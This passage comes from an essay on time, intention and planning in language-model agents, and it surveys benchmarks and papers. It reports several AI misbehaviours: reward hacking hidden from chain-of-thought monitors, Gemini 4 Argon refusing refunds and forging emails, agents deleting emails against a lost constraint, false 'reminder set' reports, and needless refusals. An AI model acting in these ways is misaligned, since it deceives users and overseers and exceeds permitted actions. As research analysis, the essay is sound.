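Access to the time doesn't help an agent that doesn't connect it with the task. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 1,864 conversations. In each, a model has already looked something up or done something for a user, who then asks a further question after a short, medium or long gap. A model that found a share price an hour ago should look it up again, but one that found the radius of the Earth should answer without checking. Human annotators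 judged each case, and the researchers kept the 3,016 on which they clearly agreed.

On this measure, random guessing scores 50 per cent. Without timestamps, the models could not tell how long the gap was, so it is unsurprising that the best of 18 scored just over 55. With a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65. The timestamps made most models look things up more often, including when there was no need. They also looked things up more as conversations grew longer, which suggests that they were judging the information's age by the number of turns, using order in the text as a substitute for clock time.

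Cheng and colleagues found that reasoning barely helped the Qwen3 models they tried it on. Timestamps appeared in fewer than 4 per cent of these models' written reasoning. A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had little effect on any model, but detailed rules with examples considerably helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Training on sample cases greatly improved the performance of small open models.

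"Temporally blind" describes the models without timestamps well, but models given timestamps seem more to misjudge how quickly prices or bookings go out of date. The gains from training also suggest that a model can learn to judge this without any new sense of time. *ChronoState* (2026) explores giving an already trained model the elapsed clock time as a hidden number, separate from the text.

### Preferring sooner or later

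An agent may know what time it is and still have to weigh a small benefit soon against a larger one later. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, looked for this preference inside Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Psychologists often describe such choices with a formula in which a reward r, due in t days, has a present value of

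V = r / (1 + kt)

A larger k means less patience. The comparison figure for humans was about 0.013, at which $100 due in 100 days is worth about $43 now. The language models' values were below 0.005, which makes the same sum worth at least $67. The value of k summarizes the choices a person or model makes, unlike the discount factor in reinforcement learning. It was not very stable in these models. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made the 4-billion-parameter model less patient and an 8-billion-parameter one more patient.

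Rios-Sialer and colleagues traced the preference to the middle and upper layers of the network, layers 17 to 35, with an especially large contribution from layer 24. They then added a direction to the model's activity to push it towards earlier or later outcomes. At layer 22, the push multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, but a stronger push damaged the model's writing. As with the rhymes, the best place to read the preference was not the best place to change it. A probe read it best at layer 26, with 99 per cent accuracy, but pushing there had a much weaker effect.

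In a further test, more relevant to action, the model chose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, up to $500,000, in ten years. The money had to arrive by a deadline one to five years away, so only the smaller sum would come in time. Yet the model chose the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended mainly on the order of the options. Several leading models chose correctly in at least 95 per cent of cases. The small model thus had a preference about time that researchers could find and shift, but it could not reliably tell which option would meet a deadline. Bratman's planner has to be able to tell, because an intention to have the money by a certain date rules out a means that will be years late.

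### Which kind of time does prospective action need?

The baker has to work in order, kneading before she bakes, and she has to know which steps she has already taken. An agent can get the order of its steps, and which ones it has finished, from its own record of the task, even after a week's pause.

She needs clock time only because other things go on without her. Her friends are coming at noon on Saturday, and the dough keeps rising whether or not she is watching. Even then, she can sometimes go by an event instead of the clock, as when she puts the loaf in the oven once the dough has doubled in size. The Sokoban agent needs neither, because nothing in its puzzle changes until it moves.

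The baker seems able to do without lived duration. James thought that people directly feel only a few seconds at a time and have to conceive hours and days "symbolically", by adding up units in thought. The baker does not feel the time between Thursday and Saturday. She sleeps through part of it and relies on a calendar for the rest, much as Sol relied on its timestamps. A feeling that the loaf has been in the oven too long may save her lunch, but a kitchen timer would do that better. If lived duration matters to the comparison, it is because it bears on whether an agent experiences a future, which none of these experiments tests.

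Heidegger would object that a clock reading means nothing until it is time *for* something. The models that ignored the timestamps in their text give this objection some support. But an agent can connect the hour with a task without feeling time pass. A more practical problem is that the agent can only read the clock while it is running. If its program stops on Thursday evening, it will miss noon on Saturday unless something else restarts it.

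## Assistants asked to do something later

On Thursday evening, a woman asks a chatbot to remind her tomorrow to buy yeast for baking on Saturday. "Sure, I'll remind you tomorrow," it replies. But the chatbot can't schedule anything, and its program won't run again until she writes to it, so she gets no reminder on Friday.

*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines an empty commitment as a promise to act after the current reply that nothing in the agent's tools or surrounding program can carry out. Unlike most broken promises, which could have been kept, an empty commitment fails as soon as the agent makes it, so a researcher can detect it from the reply and the agent's list of tools without waiting until the promised time.

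### Promises that nothing can carry out

Such a promise can fail in three ways. The yeast reminder is a *temporal* failure, because the agent won't be running when the time comes. "I'll email you the summary" is a *capability* failure if the agent has no email tool. "A colleague will call you back" is an *agentive* failure if the agent can't pass the request to anyone. Tang and colleagues also count two related failures. An agent may report "Reminder set" when it hasn't set one, or it may promise a reminder but never use the reminder tool it has.

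The researchers gave models 293 requests, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning", in five setups. One setup had no tools, and another had basic tools, including a clock and a document search. The other three each added one thing to the basic tools: a scheduler, a memory that lasts between conversations, or a way to hand cases to human staff.

Four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in 45.9 per cent of their replies when they had no tools and no information about when their program would run. They made an empty commitment in 37.2 per cent of replies and reported doing something they hadn't done in 8.7 per cent. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4 per cent. It usually replied that it couldn't do what the user asked, or explained how the user could arrange it.

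Sol also judged the replies in this experiment, including its own. Human annotators checked a sample of the small models' replies and found that Sol labelled replies as failures too often. Even if the annotators were right in every such case, the small models' failure rate would still be at least 31.5 per cent. The rate also depends on the requests, about half of which the researchers wrote from templates. On requests that came from people's commands to voice assistants, the small models failed about 26 per cent of the time.

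Tang and colleagues tried three remedies on the small models. The table shows how many percentage points each remedy changed the rate of failures and the rate of refusals to do things the agent could have done.

| Remedy | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduler | Needless refusals with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State when the agent runs and what it can remember | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
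| Instruct it to use the right tool now or say that it can't help | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check each reply and have the model rewrite the failures | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

A model that has no information about its own program might promise a reminder, just as someone who doesn't know the shop has closed might promise to buy milk. But this can explain only part of the problem, because the models without tools still failed in a quarter of their replies when they were given the facts.

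Rewriting works best, although it doesn't change the agent's tool use or set any reminders. It removes the false promise, so the woman learns that she should set an alarm herself.

Llama 3.1 8B was the model readiest to use a scheduler, doing so in 77 per cent of its replies when it had one, but it failed in half of its replies when it had no tools. Qwen3.5 9B failed less often without tools, but with a scheduler it refused 15 per cent of the requests it could have fulfilled. These models may differ more in how readily they agree to requests than in how well they judge what they can do.

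Saying "I'll remind you" is weak evidence of an intention, because someone who intends to do something also works out the steps it requires. For example, a baker who intends to bake but has no yeast works out where to get some. A model that promises a reminder for nine o'clock but doesn't use its reminder tool hasn't taken the only step the promise required.

### A simulated week

Even if the agent does run on Friday, it still has to act at the right moment, while doing something else. Psychologists call this ability *prospective memory*, and distinguish it from *retrospective memory*, the ability to recall what has happened. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests prospective memory with a text version of Virtual Week, a board game that psychologists use to study how ageing and illness affect people's memory for things they mean to do.

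The simulated week has 80 steps. At each one, the agent reads a short scene and chooses one of three ways to carry on with what it is doing, such as pouring coffee or checking the window. It can also pick any number of actions from a menu, which includes some that nobody asked for. In one scene it is making breakfast, and the menu includes taking an antibiotic at breakfast, finishing an intake form and cleaning a mug. Only the antibiotic is due. Other tasks fall due at a certain time, or when something happens that the agent will discover only by checking the clock, its email or another hidden source. Seven tasks carry over to a later day, and eleven updates cancel, move or change a task.

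Liu and Gabriel score the agent's choices over the week with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of due actions the agent picked, FP the number it picked that weren't due, and FN the number of due actions it missed. Picking actions that aren't due lowers the score, so an agent can't do well by picking everything on the menu. If three actions are due and the agent picks two and nothing else, its score for that step alone would be 4/5, or 80 per cent. If it picks one of the three and an irrelevant action, the score would be 2/5.

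Liu and Gabriel ran eight models in eight configurations. The best configuration, which let the agent switch on a "heartbeat" (a regular nudge to check the hidden sources), averaged 65.1 per cent. The paper's abstract gives this as GPT-5.4's score, but it is the average for all eight models; GPT-5.4 scored 79.1 per cent in that configuration. Agents with no aids averaged 60.0 per cent. Agents that kept a to-do list averaged 62.8 per cent and picked the fewest wrong actions.

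More reminders did not make the agents more reliable. With a compulsory reminder every 30 minutes, they completed 60 per cent of the tasks that required checking the clock, compared with 46 per cent without aids. But they also chose 489 wrong actions instead of 199, and their average score fell to 57.8 per cent. In another configuration, three helper models suggested what to check and a coordinator made the decisions. Across the eight runs, this team made 1,661 checks, compared with 106 by the agents without aids, and its average score was only 45.2 per cent.

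No configuration completed more than half of the tasks carried over to another day, or more than half of those changed by an update. In one run, Qwen3-32B checked the clock at eleven and took its routine medicine, but missed a task that had moved to the same hour. In another, GPT-5.4 missed a library pickup because it never checked the library's notices.

The menu makes one part of the test easier than real life because it names every available action. The agent only has to judge whether the time has come, not think of the action unprompted. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes this help. In one of its examples, a user mentions putting a cello in the trunk of a taxi, talks about other things for a while, and then writes "I've arrived." The model should mention the cello without being asked.

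Leading models could answer a direct question about such a fact about 98 per cent of the time, even in very long conversations, but they were less reliable at mentioning it unprompted. In short conversations, GPT-5.2 with a high reasoning setting gave 98 per cent of the needed reminders when the user wasn't also asking for something else. That may partly reflect a tendency to give too many reminders, since it stayed quiet in only 44 per cent of the cases where no reminder was needed, for instance because the user had already dealt with the problem.

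### Pending, ready and issued

Many agents keep notes in an external memory and search it for whatever resembles the current situation. This works for questions about the past, but the cue for an intention may not resemble the intention, as "I've arrived" shares no words with a remark about a cello. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 scored 60 per cent when given the whole conversation and 52 per cent when it relied on such a search. A memory system that kept the most important facts permanently in the prompt scored 62 per cent.

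Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped*, store an intention as a record of what should trigger it, what to do, and whether it is pending, done or cancelled. At each step, the language model looks for new intentions and changes to old ones. Ordinary code then picks out the records that might be due, and the model decides which to act on. With this store, DeepSeek-Chat scored 82.9 per cent on PM-Bench, compared with an average of 65.1 per cent. It scored 67.7 per cent with no store and between 46 and 58 per cent with six ordinary memory systems, some of which kept returning outdated notes.

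*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates the stages of an intention more carefully. Suppose a user asks an agent to share some slides once her manager has approved them. The intention is then *pending*. If her colleagues discuss revisions the next day, the agent may well recall the request, but it should wait. When the approval arrives, the intention becomes *ready*. It is *issued* only when the agent sends the slides, which it might put off if it can do only one thing at a time and something else comes first.

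So an intention can be pending but not yet ready, or ready but not yet issued. Bei and colleagues take these distinctions from research on people, for whom recalling an intention is separate from fitting it into what they are already doing. People also sometimes repeat an action because they recall the intention after carrying it out. To prevent such repetition, the system removes a one-off intention from the pending list once it has issued the action.

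One PM-Bench task shows why the stages matter. The agent was to call an insurance desk at a set time, but a later update cancelled the call. Two systems that searched for related memories proposed calling too early, because other events that day had led them to retrieve the memory of the call, and one of them proposed it again after the cancellation. Bei and colleagues' system waited, then dropped the intention after the call was cancelled.

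Bei and colleagues' system scored between 70 and 76 per cent on PM-Bench with five models, which scored between 42 and 52 per cent without a memory system. Two of the five also received feedback on earlier days, which the rival systems did not. Keeping intentions on a pending list accounts for little of the improvement. When the researchers made the system discard its pending intentions at every new event, the score fell by only about two points in both models they tried, though the agent could perhaps still find the original request among its other records. The improvement seems to come mostly from checking the evidence just before acting.

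An action may also fail after the agent issues it. Bei and colleagues recognise this, but their rule removes a one-off intention from the pending list once the action is issued. If the email with the slides then bounces, only the error message might prompt the agent to try again. The baker, by contrast, moves the bowl somewhere warmer when her dough stays flat, because she intended to make a loaf and doesn't have one yet.

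A planned action can also become pointless before it is due. In *Proactive AI*, Yang (2026) describes a user who mentions an interview tomorrow. The assistant prepares a good-luck message for the morning, but then the user says the interview is cancelled. A simple timer would send the message anyway, whereas Yang's system reconsiders every planned message before sending it. The system can also schedule a time to decide whether to write, without deciding what to write. This resembles the baker's partial plan on Thursday, before she has chosen a recipe.

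### Active at some moment, or all at once

An agent may act at the right time and still fail to use information it has stored. Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, trace this risk to how a language model agent puts together the text for each step from its instructions, recent messages and whatever it has retrieved. They call a part of the agent's identity, such as its role or a rule it must follow, *active* at a step if it is present in a way that can affect what the model does next. A privacy rule that is only in a database during that step is stored but not active.

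Take an agent with a name, a role and a constraint, and consider three steps in a row:

| Step | Name | Role | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | active | – | – |
| 2 | – | active | – |
| 3 | – | – | active |

The agent's name, role and constraint are each active at some step, which Perrier and Bennett call *occurrence*. But they are never all active at the same step, so there is no *co-instantiation*, as the two call it. The agent could correctly answer a question about its name at step 1, its role at step 2 and its constraint at step 3, but it would never choose an action while all three were active.

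The logic behind this is simple. Let ◇p mean that p is true at some step in the period we are looking at. Then

◇(p ∧ q) implies ◇p ∧ ◇q, but ◇p ∧ ◇q does not imply ◇(p ∧ q).

Two things can each be true at some step without ever being true at the same step. Perrier and Bennett use this distinction to define two scores. *Weak persistence* is the share of periods in which every part is active at least once, and *strong persistence* is the share in which all the parts are active at the same step at least once. If a goal is active only at even steps and a constraint only at odd ones, weak persistence is 100 per cent and strong persistence is zero for any period of two steps or more.

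If an agent's instructions state its name, role and constraint together, retrieving a long document may push part of those instructions out of the context window. Perrier and Bennett prove that this can happen but don't measure how often it does.

Perrier and Bennett also relate the distinction to consciousness. On one view, all the parts of a conscious moment must be active together, while on another they may be spread over a short period. They treat both conditions as necessary at most, so a high score on either would not show that an agent experiences anything.

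The most important case for action is a goal and its constraint. Suppose a user asks an agent to go through her inbox and suggest emails to delete, but not to act until she tells it to. The agent may start deleting emails if only the goal is active, but it does no harm if only the constraint is.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, ran almost exactly this test. When an agent's context window is nearly full, its program usually replaces the conversation so far with a summary, a step called *compaction*. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, it received a message to carry on that did not give permission to delete, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. It did so in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary had kept the constraint, and in 28 of the 75 where the constraint was missing.

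In these agents, unlike the one in the table, the goal and constraint had been active together for much of the session. A period that reaches back before the summary therefore counts towards strong persistence, even though the constraint was missing when the agent deleted the emails. Perrier and Bennett's measure is too lenient here, because the constraint needs to be active at the step where the agent acts.

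Having an instruction in its context lets an agent follow it but doesn't ensure that it will. When Wang and colleagues repeated the constraint in the first message after the summary, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions.

Summaries seem to lose constraints more often than goals. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 269 instructions that people gave coding agents. The summaries dropped 6.2 per cent of the instructions about what to build, but 36.8 per cent of those about what to leave alone. An agent can usually tell from its files what it is building, whereas a rule such as "don't touch the login page" may exist only in the conversation.

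The loss can also grow with repeated summaries. In a separate test, agents had to rebuild a program without copying the original, basing their version on it or going online. On average, the first summary left out about one of these three rules and the tenth left out about two, even though the models were told to preserve constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 left out about half a rule per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex nearly three. Some agents cheated in these runs, but lost rules don't explain why they began, since the cheating started before the first summary.

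To stop summaries from dropping constraints, Wang and colleagues kept the constraints on a separate list and added them to each summary. This preserved more than 90 per cent of them, compared with an average of 17 per cent for the ordinary summaries they tested.

A constraint such as "don't delete anything yet" works like the filter in Bratman, Israel and Pollack's design. An agent that keeps the goal but loses the constraint has lost part of what made the plan the user's, and it may pursue the goal in a way she has ruled out.

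### Diaries, alarms and commitment

People's own habits give some reason to count an instruction as an intention even if it sits in a database until a cue brings it back. The baker may put the lunch in her diary, set an alarm to buy yeast, and then forget the yeast until her phone buzzes on Friday afternoon. Nobody would conclude that she had stopped intending to bake. If her intention can depend on a phone, it seems unfair to deny an agent an intention merely because it relies on a file.

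The diary and the alarm help her in different ways, though, because she checks the diary before she agrees to other things. When her colleague suggests on Friday that they take a trip to the coast the next day, she sees the lunch in her diary and says no. An alarm set for Saturday morning wouldn't affect that decision. If it were all she had, she might accept the invitation and be reminded of the lunch only when she was already at the coast.

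On Bratman's account, an intention has to guide a person's further planning between the time it is formed and the time it is carried out. A stored instruction that is retrieved only on cue works like an alarm, so by itself it isn't an intention in his sense.

People often fail this test too, but they can still have intentions. The baker might forget about the lunch, accept the invitation and remember only that evening. It would be odd to say that she didn't intend to bake when she accepted. Once she remembers, she sees that she has made a mistake and has to cancel something. Bratman's requirements concern what a rational planner should do, so they still apply to her when she fails to meet them. An alarm can't make this kind of mistake because nothing in it compares plans, but an agent could if it checked new requests against its pending list and changed its plans when it found a clash.

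PM-Bench tests only one part of commitment, through updates that require the agent to give up or revise an intention. At each step the agent chooses between pouring coffee and checking the window, but the choice doesn't affect its score or interfere with a pending task. The agent also doesn't have to work out what a task will require, as the baker does when she realises she needs yeast. Apart from the ability to handle updates, even a perfect score would show only that the agent remembers what to do and does it on time.

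A better test would give the agent a task for Saturday that needs something it doesn't have, such as yeast, and on Friday offer it something that conflicts with the task. An agent that checks its instructions only on Saturday morning will accept the offer and then find that it has no yeast, while one that checks its pending tasks before taking on anything new could decline the offer and order the yeast in time. The better results from memories kept in the context window suggest one way to build such an agent, though a long list of tasks would leave less room there for everything else.

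An agent that passed would have a commitment of the kind Bratman describes, wherever it kept the record. Bratman's account doesn't require the agent to be aware of Saturday as something still to come, and passing wouldn't show that it was. Husserl's objection to Brentano's "past" label applies equally to a record labelled "pending", because the label is not in itself an awareness of the future.

Many assistants do not need such a commitment. The woman who asks for a reminder about yeast already intends to bake, and she will notice if the trip to the coast clashes with her lunch, so she needs only an alarm. If she instead asks the assistant to make sure there is bread on Saturday, and then stops thinking about it, an alarm is no longer enough. The assistant has to watch for conflicts and missing yeast, because nobody else is doing so.

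## Agents that put their plans into words

Before a current language model agent acts, it usually writes out some reasoning that its user may never read. When Google released its model Gemini 4 Argon in autumn 2026, the startup Andon Labs published some of Argon's reasoning from a test in which each model runs a simulated vending-machine business and is scored by its final bank balance. *Новую ИИ-модель Google Gemini 4 Argon раскритиковали в первый же день* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes an episode in which a customer wanted a refund for a faulty product. Argon reasoned that paying would reduce its balance and final score, and concluded that it should ignore the request.

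Argon also forged confirmation emails and lied to suppliers. Its reasoning about the refund seems frank by comparison and reads like an answer to Anscombe's question "Why?" But Argon might have refused the refund whatever it had written beforehand. To find out, someone would have to change the scoring, perhaps by rewarding satisfied customers, and see whether the reasoning and the refusal both changed.

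### Two meanings of "practical consciousness"

Marx and Engels, in *The German Ideology*, written around 1845, call language "practical consciousness that exists also for other men". In their account, people had to work together to get food and shelter, and language and consciousness both grew out of this need to deal with one another. People did not first have private thoughts and then find words for them. On this view, a person's thought becomes real for her because it is in a form that others can take up.

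If that is right, people can read, question and correct the plans of an agent that plans in text. Reading those plans should then be a good way to find out what the agent is doing. But in the same book, Marx and Engels also warn against taking people at their word. They begin with what people do and produce, and use this to explain what people say about themselves. In Argon's case, they would look at the unpaid refunds before reading the reasoning.

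The British sociologist Anthony Giddens uses the same phrase to mean nearly the opposite. In *The Constitution of Society* (1984), practical consciousness is what people know about how to go on in everyday life without putting it into words. A baker knows how dough feels when she has kneaded it enough, and how close to stand to a guest. Giddens calls what she can say about her actions *discursive consciousness*. He doesn't draw a fixed line between the two, since she may find the words if a visitor asks her.

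Giddens's account suggests that a written plan would leave out much of what guides an agent, and that the omissions would not be a sign of deceit. The Anthropic researchers who found rhyme words inside Claude 3.5 Haiku before it wrote them also studied how it adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the answer while another computed its last digit. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its reply described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

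This fits Giddens's expectation that know-how goes unstated. It departs from his account because the model described a common method that it had not used, whereas the baker who finds words for her kneading describes what she does. An agent asked to explain itself may therefore give a plausible account without making its know-how explicit.

### The architect, the child and the writer

Marx (1867), in *Capital Volume One*, compares an architect with a bee. The bee builds its cells more skilfully than many architects build, but even the worst architect imagines a building before constructing it. This is close to Schutz's idea of a project. Marx adds that the worker's purpose must keep governing how he works until he has finished.

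An agent that writes a plan and then acts meets the first of these conditions. The second is harder to meet. A builder might draw a house, put the drawing away and build from habit, and the house might still match the drawing. The drawing guided him only if a different drawing would have led him to build a different house.

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky studied how speech comes to have this kind of influence. In his account, speech begins between people, when an adult tells a child what to do and the child learns to direct others in the same way. Later, children talk aloud to themselves as they act, and later still this talk becomes silent. The talk also starts to come before the action. A small child names a drawing after making it, while an older child says what she is going to draw before she starts.

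In *Thought and Language* (1934), Vygotsky describes a boy whose pencil broke as he was drawing a tram. The boy muttered that it was broken, then switched to paints and painted a tram that had been in an accident. Vygotsky also found that children talked to themselves almost twice as much when he put difficulties in their way, such as a missing pencil. So he would expect an agent's words to guide it most when a task is hard. He also thought that speech becomes abbreviated as it turns inward, until it would make little sense to anyone else. If agents developed similarly, their reasoning would become harder to read as they became more skilled.

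In the chapter on speech in *Phenomenology of Perception*, Merleau-Ponty argues that a speaker completes a thought by saying it, rather than translating one she has already finished. He mentions writers who begin a book without knowing exactly what they will put in it. An agent that worked this way would not have a full plan until it had written one, so preventing it from writing would leave it with less of a plan, not just an unspoken one.

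A reasoning model does seem to work this way when it tries an approach on the page, finds a mistake and changes course. It also plans rhymes before writing them, but Merleau-Ponty never ruled out planning that comes before the words. He would probably still resist the comparison, because he regarded speech as a bodily gesture. He also distinguished speech that creates a new meaning from speech that uses existing ones. He might place everything a model writes in the second group, but most of what people say belongs there too.

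### Do the words guide the deed?

Researchers call written reasoning *faithful* if it gives the considerations that actually led to the answer. Reasoning can fall short by leaving out something that influenced the model, as Giddens would expect, or by having no effect on the answer, and these two failures need different tests.

Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested for the second in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They cut a model's reasoning short or inserted a mistake into it, then checked whether the final answer changed. The answer often changed on some sets of questions but rarely on others, where the model made little use of what it had written. The models were much weaker than current ones, but this kind of intervention is still the right test.

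In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested whether models' written reasoning leaves out things that influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. In the other replies, the models gave reasons for the answer but left out the hint that had changed it.

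OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) reports that a reasoning model often stated, in coherent sentences, its intention to subvert a task and its strategy for doing so. GPT-4o, an older model, could detect much of this cheating by reading the reasoning. The paper leaves open whether such reasoning is complete, but even incomplete reasoning can reveal a plan.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut, or *reward hack*, is a way to score well without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that passes its tests but doesn't work. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

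*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not produce a released model. The 61 per cent refers to how often hacking-related terms appeared in the reasoning. Over the same period, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26 per cent. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly level, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop.

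At the end of the run, the model was still mentioning nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, though with far fewer of the terms that would reveal them. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26 per cent, say from 100 to 126, the number the model mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46.

When penalized for writing about shortcuts, the model wrote about them less but took them more often. This is strong evidence that it didn't need to write about shortcuts openly in order to take them, but it doesn't show that what it still wrote had no effect. Training changed the whole network, so the model may have learned to do silently what it had previously worked out in writing. It may also have learned to refer to shortcuts in ways that the researchers' measures missed.

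Sid Black and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, trained models with a penalty for drifting too far from their original behaviour. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that this penalty could make the models' written reasoning unfaithful, even though it did not target shortcuts.

On some tasks, models seem less able to write one thing and do another. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, summarises Google's finding that Argon can often write reasoning that gets past a monitor when it has a motive to, but that doing so harms its performance on hard tasks. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so on a long problem it has to store intermediate results, and the text is the obvious place for them. Copying a professor's answer requires no intermediate results, which may be why the models in Chen and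 colleagues' study could so easily leave the hint unmentioned.

Vygotsky's expectation therefore fits the evidence better than the claim that the words always or never matter. An agent's reasoning is most likely to guide what it does when the agent couldn't do the task without writing. Models also differ in how well they can control what appears in their reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, does this better than any current model. This skill makes the text less reliable as evidence, even if the model rarely uses it.

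The idea that language exists for others also helps explain Google's result. Someone who writes notes for herself has no reason to leave out an embarrassing step. If her employer starts reading them and deducting pay for such steps, she has a reason to write them differently, and they become partly a message to her employer. Google's penalty changed the role of the model's reasoning in a similar way, though the model did not need to understand that anyone was reading. For this reason, Google avoids training directly against its reasoning monitors, and Mowshowitz quotes its appeal to other companies to keep reasoning readable.

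### Robots that learned words with movements

Language models learned most of their words from text. Tani's group has built robots that learn words and movements together, so a robot connects a phrase such as "push left" from the start with what happens when it pushes something. For *Development of Compositionality and Generalization through Interactive Learning of Language and Action* (2024; published in *Science Robotics* in 2025), Vijayaraghavan, Queißer and colleagues trained a network on recordings of a robot arm moving coloured blocks.

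Each recording combined video, the angles of the arm's joints and a short sentence. Five colours and eight actions, such as "grasp" and "put on blue", gave forty possible commands. One part of the network handled vision, another the joints and a third the words. A short list of numbers linked each sentence to its movement and limited how far the two could differ in structure. Given a command, the trained network computed a sequence of joint angles and predicted the video that would result if the arm followed them.

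The researchers withheld some combinations of actions and colours from training. A network might learn "grasp red" and "move blue left", for example, and then have to work out "move red left". It did this better when its training included a wider variety of colours and actions. With the larger vocabularies, it did well after training on 60 per cent of the combinations, but 40 per cent was too few even with the largest. When it failed, it usually planned a competent movement but applied it to the wrong block, or chose the right block and moved it in the wrong way.

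The network represented similar actions with similar numbers, and with the larger vocabularies it arranged the actions in much the same way for each colour. So it had, to some extent, separated actions from the objects they were performed on, and the similarities between movements had shaped how it organised the words. Without working memory and visual attention, the error in its predicted video on new combinations was almost four times as large.

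This robot forms something like the architect's imagined building. But the tests compared its imagined movements with recordings, without having the arm carry them out. Each plan took several minutes to work out, and because the images were low-resolution, a block's position could have been wrong by several centimetres.

In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025) let a simulated robot learn by acting. It has two wheels, an arm, a camera and touch sensors. Six verbs, six colours and five shapes make 180 commands, such as "push left magenta dumbbell", and the robot trained on 60 of them. It receives one reward for carrying out a command and another for *curiosity*, meaning actions whose results change its estimate of its surroundings. A second voice names any goal the robot achieves, even an uncommanded one, so it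 can learn what "push left" means by accidentally pushing something left.

| Training | Possible commands | Success on untrained commands |
|---|---|---|
| With curiosity, 60,000 rounds | 180 | 85.1% |
| Without curiosity, 60,000 rounds | 180 | 41% |
| Without curiosity, 120,000 rounds | 180 | 80.8% |
| With curiosity, 60,000 rounds | 48 | 29% |

Curiosity thus sped up learning but was not essential to it. Vocabulary mattered more, because a robot that had learned a third of the 48 commands could seldom carry out the rest. Tinker and colleagues also let a trained robot see only the first image of a trial and continue from its own predictions. It predicted the scene well enough to touch the top of a yellow pillar when told to. A robot halfway through training wandered about and looked at an object that wasn't there.

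Words clearly guide action in these robots, because researchers can change the command and get a different movement, a test that the drawing in the drawer could not pass. But the commands always come from someone else, and the robot cannot ask what they mean or object to them. In Vygotsky's terms, it is like a child who can follow an adult's instructions but has not yet learned to direct herself with speech. A language model agent, by contrast, writes itself instructions fluently, but it learned the words without making the corresponding movements.

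The two kinds of system could complement each other, but learning through movement contributes less to meaning than the group's institute suggests. *New, embodied AI reveals how robots and toddlers learn to understand*, from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST), proposes that the word "suffering" would carry more emotional weight for a network like the robot arm's than for a language model. Nothing in the experiment supports this, because the arm learned about blocks, which could not hurt it. Tani is more cautious in OIST's *Curious robots mimic how children can learn to understand language*, noting that the robots do not think like children and that their situation is very abstract.

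### Words without a shared world

A phenomenologist can object that neither kind of system has what makes words meaningful. Long before a baby can talk, she exchanges looks, sounds and movements with the people who care for her. She learns words during these exchanges, from people who eat, tire and feel pain as she does. In his late work, Husserl calls the world that people share and take for granted the *lifeworld*. A model has the sentences that people produced in that world but has never lived in it with them. On this view, "leave the dough to rise" in an agent's file is a plan only because a person can read it as one.

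A critic could accept that a model finds every relevant fact about bread and still hold that its words get their meaning entirely from us, so this objection is separate from the complaint that machines can't work out what is relevant. People also readily assume there is a speaker behind fluent sentences, because until recently every fluent sentence had come from one. The objection applies to Tani's robots too, even though they have bodies. In one experiment, Tinker and colleagues swapped the meanings of two commands, so that the robot earned its reward for "watch magenta pillar" by going near a green pole. By the end, the robots carried out the swapped commands about half the time on average. Each command came to mean whatever the tutor rewarded, and the robot had no other interactions with the tutor that might have made the swap seem strange.

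The best reply to the objection begins with Marx and Engels, although they seem to support it. If language exists for others, as they argue, the meaning of a word doesn't depend on a private experience behind it. A woman blind from birth can learn a lot about colours from other people, and can truthfully tell a friend that his coat doesn't match his shoes. Her words have meaning because she uses them in a community that can correct her. A language model agent also uses words where people and events can correct it. If it writes "order yeast" but orders yoghurt, the shop delivers yoghurt and the baker complains.

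This reply works better for some words than for others. If an agent orders yeast, checks the delivery and returns the wrong item, its use of "yeast" depends on yeast, and its written plan can be about bread even if it has never eaten any. It is much less clear what its use of "tired" or "hungry" depends on, beyond how people have used those words. Marx and Engels would also insist that people needed language to live, whereas a model produces it without any such need. This difference is serious, but it concerns why anyone has plans at all and doesn't prevent a written plan from guiding what an agent does.

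### Answering for what one says

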